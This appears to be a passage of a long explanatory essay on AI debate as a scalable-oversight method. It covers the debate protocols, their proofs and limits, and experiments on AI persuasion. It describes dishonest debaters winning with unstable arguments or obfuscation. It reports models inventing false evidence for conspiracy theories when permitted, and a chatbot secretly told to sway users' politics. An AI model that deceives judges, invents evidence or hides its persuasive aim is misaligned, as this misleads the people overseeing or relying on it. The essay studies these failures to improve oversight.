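The false argument about RSA-2048 worked because Alice could say "there is no factor in this range" without justifying it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed rules that don't allow this. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check one at a time. Bob either accepts it or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

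Bob can win without special insight by going through the steps in order, predicting what a person would say about each, and stopping at the first bad one. Alice would have to write out every trial division to defend her claim about RSA-2048, and there are far too many for any computer.

If the argument has T steps, the honest debater must do work roughly proportional to T log T, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however large T is. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, the honest debater might have needed exponentially many steps. The new result formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though for a narrower class of problems.

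The rules also have to handle steps that people judge differently. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has been told to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. She leaves one out and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. Under the rules in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), Bob can accept the probability at each such step or abort the debate. If he aborts, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4; otherwise Bob wins.

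Alice might still cheat by getting a thousand probabilities slightly wrong, each by too little for the raters to notice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how fast small errors add up. If no probability of a yes answer changes by more than ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K × ε, for some fixed number K. The number of human judgments grows with K², so the method saves little once K approaches the square root of T.

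"A fixed number" can also be large. If the constants in the published rules are taken literally, the judge must collect about 20 million answers on the disputed step even when K is 1, because the raters must measure a probability to within about one part in 600. (A Lean version of the proof uses different constants.) The published rules then guarantee the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning, so the judge would have to repeat the debate and accept the majority result.

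A bigger limitation is that a debater must be able to write out the whole argument. If a model's own 1,000 steps take a million to explain to a person, the model must now write out all million. For a piece of software, Alice would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. The 2018 design was attractive because the debaters expanded only the part in dispute, and these rules remove that advantage.

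### Making the liar find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the step-by-step narrowing in prover-estimator debate, which they first published in 2025 and revised in July 2026. The debaters now have different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes the claim and Bob, the estimator, attaches probabilities:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is to be right.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
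3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until they reach one that the judge can decide.

Alice gains points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses them if she is wrong. The bigger the error, the more points are at stake. She can also show that Bob is inconsistent when his probabilities for the sub-claims don't fit the one he gave for the claim above them.

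In the RSA example, Bob knows that the number has a factor but not where it is. Under the old rules, he had to pick the range containing it. Now he says that exactly one of Alice's two ranges contains a factor, with a 50% chance for each. To score, Alice has to say which of his 50% figures is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she gains half a point as often as she loses it. Her average score is therefore zero, and Bob, as the estimator, wins if neither debater can find the flaw.

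A programmer reviewing a colleague's code can do something similar. If the code is one enormous function, the reviewer may not be able to find the bug, but can still say that each part has a fair chance of being wrong. The colleague then has to supply tests that make the code more believable.

### Why honest arguments need to be stable

The danger is that Bob can also use vague doubts against true claims. Suppose that Alice's claim that most of 99 papers support her conclusion is true this time. To deny it, Bob has to give probabilities for the individual papers that are consistent with his denial.

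If 66 papers support the conclusion, Bob has to claim that 17 of them don't. He can spread the doubt evenly by giving each paper a 74% chance of supporting it, but that is a large error, and Alice can show it by having the judge read any one of them. If only 50 papers support the conclusion, Bob can claim that exactly one of them doesn't and that he doesn't know which. Each paper then has a 98% chance, which is almost right, so Alice gains almost nothing by having the judge read one.

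The scoring makes the difference exact. With one round of splitting, and rules designed for arguments about as robust as the first, Alice gets up to 1/16 of a point if Bob agrees with her at the start. She gets up to 1/4 for catching an inconsistency and up to 1 point when the judge decides the last claim. Her average scores when she tells the truth are:

| What Bob does | 66 of 99 papers support her | 50 of 99 papers support her |
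|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Denies the claim, then tells the truth about the papers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Denies the claim and doubts every supporting paper a little | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Bob wants Alice's score to be as low as possible. He does best by telling the truth when there are 66 papers, but by lying when there are 50, and then Alice's correct claim loses.

A way of splitting a claim into sub-claims is stable if small errors in the sub-claims do not overturn the main claim. Formally, it is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the main claim has at most a probability ρ × ε of coming out wrong. A lower ρ means greater stability. A two-thirds majority has a ρ of about 4, while a proof with 10,000 steps, all of which must be right, has a ρ of 10,000.

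This has to hold however the errors are related. Suppose a claim is true if at least two of three papers are right, and Bob gives each paper a 90% chance of being right. If the errors were independent, the claim would have a 97% chance of being true. But Bob can say that whenever one paper is wrong, exactly one of the others is wrong too, which lowers the chance to 85%. The first version of the theorem failed for a similar reason. It limited the error in each sub-claim's probability given the others, while the corrected version limits the error in each sub-claim's probability taken alone.

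Completeness depends on stability because an honest Alice needs Bob's denial to produce a large error somewhere further down the argument. Soundness doesn't, because when Alice lies, Bob only has to give probabilities she can't fault, and he can do that even if her argument is unstable. If 49 papers support her and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a 49.5% chance and Alice's average score is zero. A developer can therefore use these rules without knowing whether an argument is stable, since the worst result of instability is that a true claim loses.

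### What the proof leaves out

The proof shows that good probabilities exist for Bob, but gives no practical way to find them. It starts him with a uniform guess, corrects his probabilities slightly whenever Alice can detect a systematic error in them, and shows that he needs only a limited number of corrections. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so nobody could run this procedure, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note. Training would have to find good probabilities some other way, and Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, found that it didn't in their test with a small model.

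Bob's work also grows very fast with the number of sub-claims in each split. With q sub-claims, the bound contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about 33,000 when q is 5 and about 10⁸⁹ when q is 99. So the guarantee is useful in practice only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts, and she would have to arrange the 99 papers in small groups.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. Alice does best by answering nearly all of them correctly, but she may still get away with a lie on a particular one. Bob's probabilities are also good only against the Alice he faces. The proof assumes that Alice chooses her strategy first and Bob responds to it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

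In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the method requires Bob to know what Alice knows. He said this should roughly hold if they are copies of one model and Bob can see Alice's reasoning. It would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

The other problem was bias in the judge. Suppose people always rate gloomy claims as improbable. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which to pursue, so she can steer the debate towards places where people's answers contradict each other. Bob must then either disagree with the judge or contradict himself, and loses points either way. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. In his view, debate is a quick way to find the answer people would reach if they checked everything, and it may not help if that answer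 is biased.

### Does this solve the original problem?

Beth Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, was impressed by the mathematics. But she thought the result should not change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into parts. She also found the title *Avoiding Obfuscation* a bit misleading.

Irving replied that he agreed. He hoped for more experiments with people and question sets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The original post had also said the paper did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

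Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, was less ready to agree. He suggested that anyone who had thought obfuscation let false claims win should now be much less worried. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a problem of completeness. Anyone can keep out false arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The question in the 2020 post was how to tell obfuscated arguments from equally long honest ones, and she didn't think the new rules solved the post's examples.

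Barnes seems right about this. The new rules improve on ignoring all long arguments, because they accept the stable ones. But they provide no way to distinguish honest unstable arguments from dishonest ones, so they reject both.

Barnes saw two remaining hopes. One is that the problem rarely comes up in practice, perhaps because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct outside mathematics, or because most things a debater knows have a short, stable argument behind them. She thought counterexamples to this last idea were easy to find, but perhaps not common. For example, a model that has learned to translate without ever seeing a translation may know that its translation of a sentence is right but have no such argument for it.

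The other hope is for rules that use what the debaters know about where a flaw would be. In the proof that a primality test works, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, so they would find a false step if there were one, but nobody can do the same in the search for factors. If rules could be based on this difference, Alice could win with a long, fragile argument only when it was true.

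### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

In October 2026, the three researchers who had corrected the stability theorem and Brown-Cohen published simpler rules that accept the same kinds of argument as prover-estimator debate. In the version by Li and colleagues, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true or false. She loses immediately if her answers don't imply her main claim. Bob then calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round. The judge checks the last sub-claim.

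The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives every sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the main claim has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims for which this is possible.

If the majority is 66 of 99 papers, overturning it takes 17 errors, so Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the majority is exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers, the total is 4. If the majority is 50 of 99, one error is enough, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50.

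Bob then picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main claim is false, her wrong answers must be enough to overturn it, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob's chance of picking one of them is therefore at least 1 divided by the sensitivity, which is why it was about one in four for the two-thirds majority and one in 50 for the bare majority. The weights can differ. If the conclusion also depended on one essential experiment, Bob would give that experiment a weight of 1 and check it about 20% of the time.

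An argument can have one or a few essential premises without losing. Two premises that must both be true have a sensitivity of only 2. The problem is having many places where a single error would defeat the argument.

When an argument is split repeatedly, the sensitivities of the rounds multiply. The five-level argument that needed about a thousand debates had a sensitivity of 4 in every round, and 4⁵ is 1,024. The judge would need to hold about 3,070 debates to be 95% sure of catching Alice. If the sensitivity were 50 in every round, Bob might trace the lie to the bottom level only once in 312 million debates.

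Splitting a claim into fewer parts doesn't avoid this. In the dispute over a million payments, each total depends on only two half-totals, so the sensitivity is 2, but the debate has 20 rounds. Bob picks a half at random under the new rules, even if he knows the true half-totals, so he may need about a million debates to reach the wrong payment.

### Why honesty no longer depends on the opponent

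In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to adapt his probabilities to the way Alice lies. Under the new rules, he only needs to know the structure of her argument, not which sub-claims are true or how clever she is. His chance of catching her has the same lower limit whatever she does.

An honest Alice doesn't have to worry about Bob either. If her claim is correct, and she can split it in a way that isn't too sensitive and answer each part correctly, every check will come out in her favour. Li and colleagues therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is best for each whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for each question, not only on average. Li and colleagues expect this kind of game to be easier to train on, because neither debater has to adapt as the other changes.

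The advantage of honesty can be very small, though. In the five-round example, an honest Alice wins every debate, but a dishonest one may win 1,023 out of 1,024. A model might go through a thousand training debates before it lost one by lying. Prover-estimator debate has the same problem, since the gap between the rewards for honesty and for lying also shrinks with every round.

The debaters also need a rule, agreed at the start, for getting from the sub-claims to the main claim. In the example, the rule is that people should believe a conclusion if most papers support it. But if most of the papers share the same mistake, Alice can follow the rules and still win with a false conclusion.

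### Why better rules alone won't fix it

Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules could do much better without some further source of information. In a one-round example, suppose all 50 papers must support Alice for her claim to be true, and a checker has time to read five. Whatever method the checker uses, at least one paper has no more than a 10% chance of being among the five. The right verdict if all 50 papers support Alice is the opposite of the right verdict if only that paper doesn't. But at least 90% of the time, the checker sees exactly the same thing in both cases and has to give the same verdict.

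For an argument with several rounds, the number of questions a checker must ask grows in proportion to the sensitivity raised to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds and a sensitivity of 4, a checker must ask at least 922 questions to be right 95% of the time in both cases. This is true even if the checker can see the whole argument in advance, has help from an honest Bob and can talk to Alice as much as it likes.

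Doubly-efficient debate needs only one or a few human judgments. This is consistent with the count of 922, which includes every time Bob works out what a person would say, as he does for every step under those rules. The debaters therefore do most of the work, as in the result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that a judge needs to inspect only a few dozen bits.

The theorem applies only if human judgment is a black box. For ordinary computer programs, theorists get much stronger results by using the program's code. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment. They are more hopeful about finding another way around the black-box assumption, or about using the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice.

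The same difficulty arises without debate. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed methods in which a single AI system proves its answer to a checker without an opponent, so that they wouldn't have to assume that two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. But when the answer depends on human judgment, their method also requires that the answer stay the same if a small fraction of those judgments are wrong. They cite an earlier proof that no single-prover method works for every calculation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the checker has to check them all.

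### Which true claims lose

A true claim loses if its only support is long, fragile and informal. A fragile argument can still win if it is short, because Alice can write it out in full. A long argument can win if it has enough support to survive some errors. In mathematics, even a long and fragile argument can win if a proof checker accepts it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and using their own rules for the rest.

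A long legal contract might be an example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Suppose Alice correctly claims that none of a contract's 10,000 provisions contains a serious mistake. One bad provision would make her claim false, so the claim's sensitivity is 10,000.

Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people, or asking the same question in different words, and taking the majority answer. That protects against a reader's slip, but a real mistake in any of 10,000 separate places would still make Alice wrong, and rearranging the argument can't bring its overall sensitivity below that number. To make her claim less fragile, she would need a different kind of evidence, such as a long record of similar contracts holding up in court, and that would probably support a weaker conclusion.

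For other claims, it isn't clear whether a robust argument exists. Pfau proposed testing this with questions about mathematical taste. The debaters, but not the judge, can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and they argue about whether the proof uses some other theorem. A debater would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

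Alice's position is much easier to defend under these rules if she says that the contract does contain a serious mistake and names the provision. Her claim then depends on one sub-claim, its sensitivity is 1, and the judge can settle it by reading that provision. So if a debater can find the fault, a true claim that something is wrong is much easier to defend than a true claim that nothing is wrong.

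## What should a judge make of an argument from a system that could argue either side?

On many questions, a judge has only an argument that sounds convincing, with nothing as easy to check as one provision of a contract. The judge also knows that the same system could have made the opposite answer sound convincing. How much weight the argument deserves depends on how often the system could produce one as good for a false claim.

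Suppose a client thinks there is a 30% chance that a contract contains a serious mistake, and asks an AI system to argue that it does. When there is a mistake, the system makes a convincing case 95% of the time, but it is skilled enough to do the same for 95% of sound contracts. Out of 1,000 such contracts, 300 contain a mistake, and the client hears a convincing case against 285 of them. The other 700 are sound, and the client hears a convincing case against 665 of them. So 285 of the 950 convincing cases are right, which is 30%, and hearing one should not change the client's estimate.

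A system would be more useful if it were worse at arguing for false claims. If it could make a convincing case against only 40% of sound contracts, the client would hear 280 false cases and 285 true ones, and the probability of a mistake in the contract would rise to about 50%.

Bayes's rule gives the general formula:

odds after the argument = odds before it × (chance of a convincing case if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false)

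The client starts with odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 95/95 for the stronger system leaves them unchanged, and multiplying by 95/40 for the weaker one makes them about even. The rule also applies when the system fails to make a convincing case. A failure by the weaker system should lower the client's probability from 30% to about 3%, while a failure by the stronger one should leave it at 30%.

As a system gets better at arguing for false claims, its arguments for true ones become weaker evidence. This happens even if the system is honest, as long as the judge can't tell that it is. Weisenthal's complaint about language models is right to that extent.

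The system's ability to argue either side matters much less if the client can check part of the case. Suppose the system says that clause 14 makes a payment due on 31 June. The client reads the clause and finds that date. June has 30 days, so the contract contains a mistake, whatever the system was trying to do. If a check like this confirms a mistake in 90% of faulty contracts and 1% of sound ones, it raises the client's probability that the contract is faulty from 30% to about 97%. The system's eloquence doesn't affect that figure, and the system helped only by telling the client where to look.

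The percentages also depend on the listener. A contract lawyer might find few of the false cases convincing, so the same argument could count as evidence to the lawyer but not to a layperson.

### People who can hide facts but not forge them

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between people with a stake in a decision brings out all the relevant information. In their theory, the parties can withhold facts, but the decision-maker can verify anything they present.

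Suppose an inspector has given every hotel in a resort a grade from 1 to 5. A hotel can publish its grade or keep quiet, but can't forge one. A hotel with a 5 will publish it. A guest who sees no grade can then infer that the grade is at most 4, so a hotel with a 4 does better to publish too, and so on down to 1. A sceptical guest therefore learns every grade, even with no competitor to reveal it. This works only if the guest knows that every hotel has a grade and that hotels want to look good. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and what the parties want.

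A more trusting guest might assume that a hotel with no published grade is average. Hotels with a 1 or a 2 will then withhold their grades. But if a rival hotel knows those grades, it will publish them to win customers. When the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even remove the decision-maker's need for scepticism and prior knowledge.

Competition between parties does not always bring out the relevant facts. If a resort's beach is polluted, for example, none of its hotels has a reason to mention it. Milgrom and Roberts found that in some settings a decision-maker needs to be sceptical as well as to hear from competing parties.

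Scepticism alone also works less well when a party may have nothing to report, a possibility that *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines. Suppose the inspector has visited only half the hotels, a hotel can't prove it wasn't visited, and all five grades are equally common. Silence no longer implies a bad grade. A guest should expect a silent hotel to deserve about 2.6 on average, so hotels with a 1 or a 2 still gain by hiding their grades.

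These results are fairly encouraging for debate. One debater wins only if the other loses, so if both know the same facts, each will reveal whatever the other would like to hide. The judge then doesn't have to work out what is missing.

But the judge must be able to verify what the debaters present. If hotels could print certificates that guests couldn't tell from real ones, every hotel would show a 5 and every rival would say it was really a 1. According to Vaccari (2023), the decision-maker can rely on well-informed parties when misreporting is prohibitively expensive. Little deters a language model from inventing a statistic unless somebody checks the figure or the model's developer has trained it not to.

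Facts can mislead when an interested party chooses which ones to present. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has a low lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but a buyer should still wonder what the salesman's other charts show.

The same fact can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on who picked it. Suppose a good hotel has 60 favourable reviews out of 100, a bad one has 40, and a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular hotel is good. If a system picks out five genuine favourable reviews, the chance stays at 30%, because the system could have found five for either kind of hotel. If a guest instead picks five reviews at random and all are favourable, the chance rises to about 78%.

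### Ignoring arguments that one can't assess

If a judge can't check anything, Bayes's rule may seem to imply that the judge should ignore the argument. The blogger Scott Alexander defended such a policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend had complained that many people lack the basic skill of accepting a conclusion after hearing a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but later decided that this skill would be a disaster for most people.

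When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so stupid. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed his mind several more times, much as the judge did in the holiday debate.

Alexander got out of this by reading other cranks, not by reading further replies. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, and their theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that in ancient history he found false arguments about as convincing as true ones, in which case "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way". He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe, and he will not change his mind even if a brilliant argument against it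 makes complete sense to him.

By reading the other cranks, Alexander was in effect estimating how often he would find a false theory convincing, which appears in the denominator of Bayes's rule. Anybody can run a similar test on a chatbot by asking it to argue for several incompatible answers. If all the arguments sound right, none of them should count for much.

The policy leaves people with the beliefs they already had, so it is only as reliable as the source of those beliefs. Relying on archaeologists is reasonable, but Alexander points out that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles, and someone there who ignores all weird arguments will go on believing in astrology. He also thinks that only people with little or none of this defence can discover that something everybody believes is wrong and get others to consider it, though they are also the people most likely to become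 homeopaths or terrorists.

The contract example gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. A client who ignores every convincing case from the weaker system avoids 280 false alarms but misses 285 real mistakes. With the stronger system, the client avoids 665 false alarms and misses the same 285 mistakes, which may be worthwhile if false alarms are expensive.

Alexander limits the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise mostly trusts his own reasoning. A person supervising an AI system that knows far more than they do may know similarly little about most of the questions that matter. The policy would keep them from being talked into anything, but their existing beliefs would then decide every debate.

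### What happens when people hear one side

In experiments, people do not ignore persuasive AI systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

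The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most returned after losing to the AI and spent another eight hours practising against it and seeing what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
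|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In another experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by about 21p.

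Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can send. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

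Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These are correlations between group averages, so they don't prove that false claims work as well as true ones. But participants seem to have been very bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

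Policy questions have no agreed answers, so these experiments can't show whether the AI led people towards the truth. Conspiracy theories are a better test. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and 91% of these theories were false according to fact-checking. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically significant, and participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger. On average, this system was therefore close to the one that can argue equally well against faulty and sound contracts.

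Large shifts in belief were more common among people who heard the true side, though. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of those who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Costello and colleagues then told a standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, which left it free to omit facts but less able to make false claims. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%. Those arguments raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 before, while its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

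Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. When it did argue for a theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. This matches what we would expect from the hotel example when a trusting guest hears from only one hotel.

However, a developer can't count on every model to restrain itself. When Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories or refused. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of their claims for the theories were false.

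### When it pays to listen

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for being correct. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

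People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. This rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The average of these two figures is 68.8%, so people would have done at least as well ignoring Claude. The human persuaders were less effective in both directions, and their average was 70.2%, the same as for people working alone.

If people had responded in the same way but Claude had argued for the right answer on more than about 55% of the questions, listening to it would have made them more accurate. At 80%, they would have been right about 77% of the time. So a judge who can't check a system's arguments would still benefit from knowing how often it argues for the truth when nobody tells it which side to take. Someone would have to measure that rate on questions with known answers, and it might not hold for harder ones.

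Quiz takers learned something about Claude's reliability. They went along with it 72.6% of the time before they had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, and 60.5% of the time afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made no real difference. As the quiz went on, Claude lost influence mainly when it argued for wrong answers, which suggests that people became more discerning as well as more suspicious. But they could recognize some of Claude's wrong answers because they already knew the right ones. A judge who can't check a system's work may get few such chances to learn how reliable it is.

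### Eight weeks of hints

Participants in most persuasion experiments are there to have a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what a chatbot could do in ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

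In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the normal chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hints moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect.

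The secret instructions could not have influenced many users, because four in ten never saw basic income mentioned. The chatbot brought it up in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested there would be more openings had over twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them, but they were no more persuaded.

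Timing may also exaggerate the gap. Participants gave their views immediately after the open conversation, but the hints could be weeks old. Persuasion seems to fade a lot. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These findings are reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into conversations about other things, but less so about oversight. A judge has agreed to read a long argument on the question at issue, which is much closer to the open conversation. The judge also usually gives a verdict straight afterwards, so it won't help that the effect would have faded by the following year.

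### Warning people that a system wants to persuade them

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested what happens when people know a chatbot's purpose by having 1,500 British adults talk to one that argued for a policy. When there was no notice, the chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent notice saying it was an AI made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and its orders to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

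A vaguer warning may work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people only that developers and others can prompt AI systems to persuade, and that such systems may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take had no detectable further effect.

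People therefore discount an argument when they know its source would have made it anyway, though only by about half. It's hard to say whether that is too little, because a biased source can still supply useful facts, and these were political questions with no right answer to measure people against. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to find ways of making people more discerning rather than just more sceptical. If a warning halves the effect of good and bad arguments alike, it is a milder form of Alexander's policy and has the same drawback.

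A judge in a debate knows which answer each debater is defending and that both are trying to win. That should make either one less persuasive than a chatbot with a hidden purpose. But discounting both sides equally won't help the judge decide between them.

### What a second speaker could change

All these experiments are forms of consultancy. They give good reason to distrust a judge who hears one speaker and can't check the claims, but they are much weaker evidence about a judge who hears both sides.

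In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI and the champions talked to different people rather than arguing against each other, and the AI did better partly by sending more text. If two copies of one model debated under the same word limit, neither would have that advantage. A generous limit could still cause trouble, because a debater probably can't answer 37 claims in the same number of words it took to make them.

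If the effects found by Costello and colleagues were additive, a person who heard both cases would end up believing the conspiracy theory about 1.5 points more than at the start. The two arguments would nearly cancel out, so the judge would learn almost nothing from hearing both.

Some evidence suggests that the effects don't simply add up. After GPT-4o had argued for a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, then used a second AI conversation to correct its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and finished 5.8 points below where it had started. So a second speaker who knows which claims are false can more than reverse the first speaker's effect on belief, at least when the researchers vouch for the correction and the first speaker can't reply. In a real debate nobody vouches for either side, and a dishonest debater can offer false corrections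 of true arguments. The experiments did not test how well false corrections work.

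## When two AI systems debate, do judges reach the right answer?

People have usually judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing one AI system argue alone. AI judges have had mixed results. But most of the experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win, which were probably easier to judge than the systems people worry about.

### The standard test

Researchers can score a judge only on questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. Most experiments up to 2024 used long stories for this. One of the researchers says in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long and that the debaters have read them but the judge hasn't. One debater defends the right answer to a question about the story and the other defends a wrong one. Both can quote passages, and the judge can see that the quotations are genuine.

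A judge who guesses will be right half the time. Researchers usually also compare debate with two other conditions. In one, the judge answers without hearing any arguments, which shows how much they already knew. In the other, called consultancy, a single consultant argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant does no better than one who guesses.

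A debater can win often without helping the judge find the right answer. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* defines a debater's win rate as how often the judge picks its side, averaged over debates in which it defends each answer. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the right answer when two copies of the same debater argue. A debater that got better at defending both right and wrong answers would beat weaker opponents more often, but judge accuracy might not improve.

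### When only the debaters have read the story

In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for both a right and a wrong answer, first in one turn and later in two. Neither format significantly improved people's accuracy.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had more success after hiring about half of New York University's debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Zhang and colleagues point out that many mistakes in the consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same story can prevent this by quoting the passage.

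Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they answered without the story or a debate. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the one a judge model rated highest. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. The most persuasive debaters were better at defending right answers than wrong ones, which is early evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

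More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. But the AI judge in those experiments believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, so almost any consultant could have fooled it.

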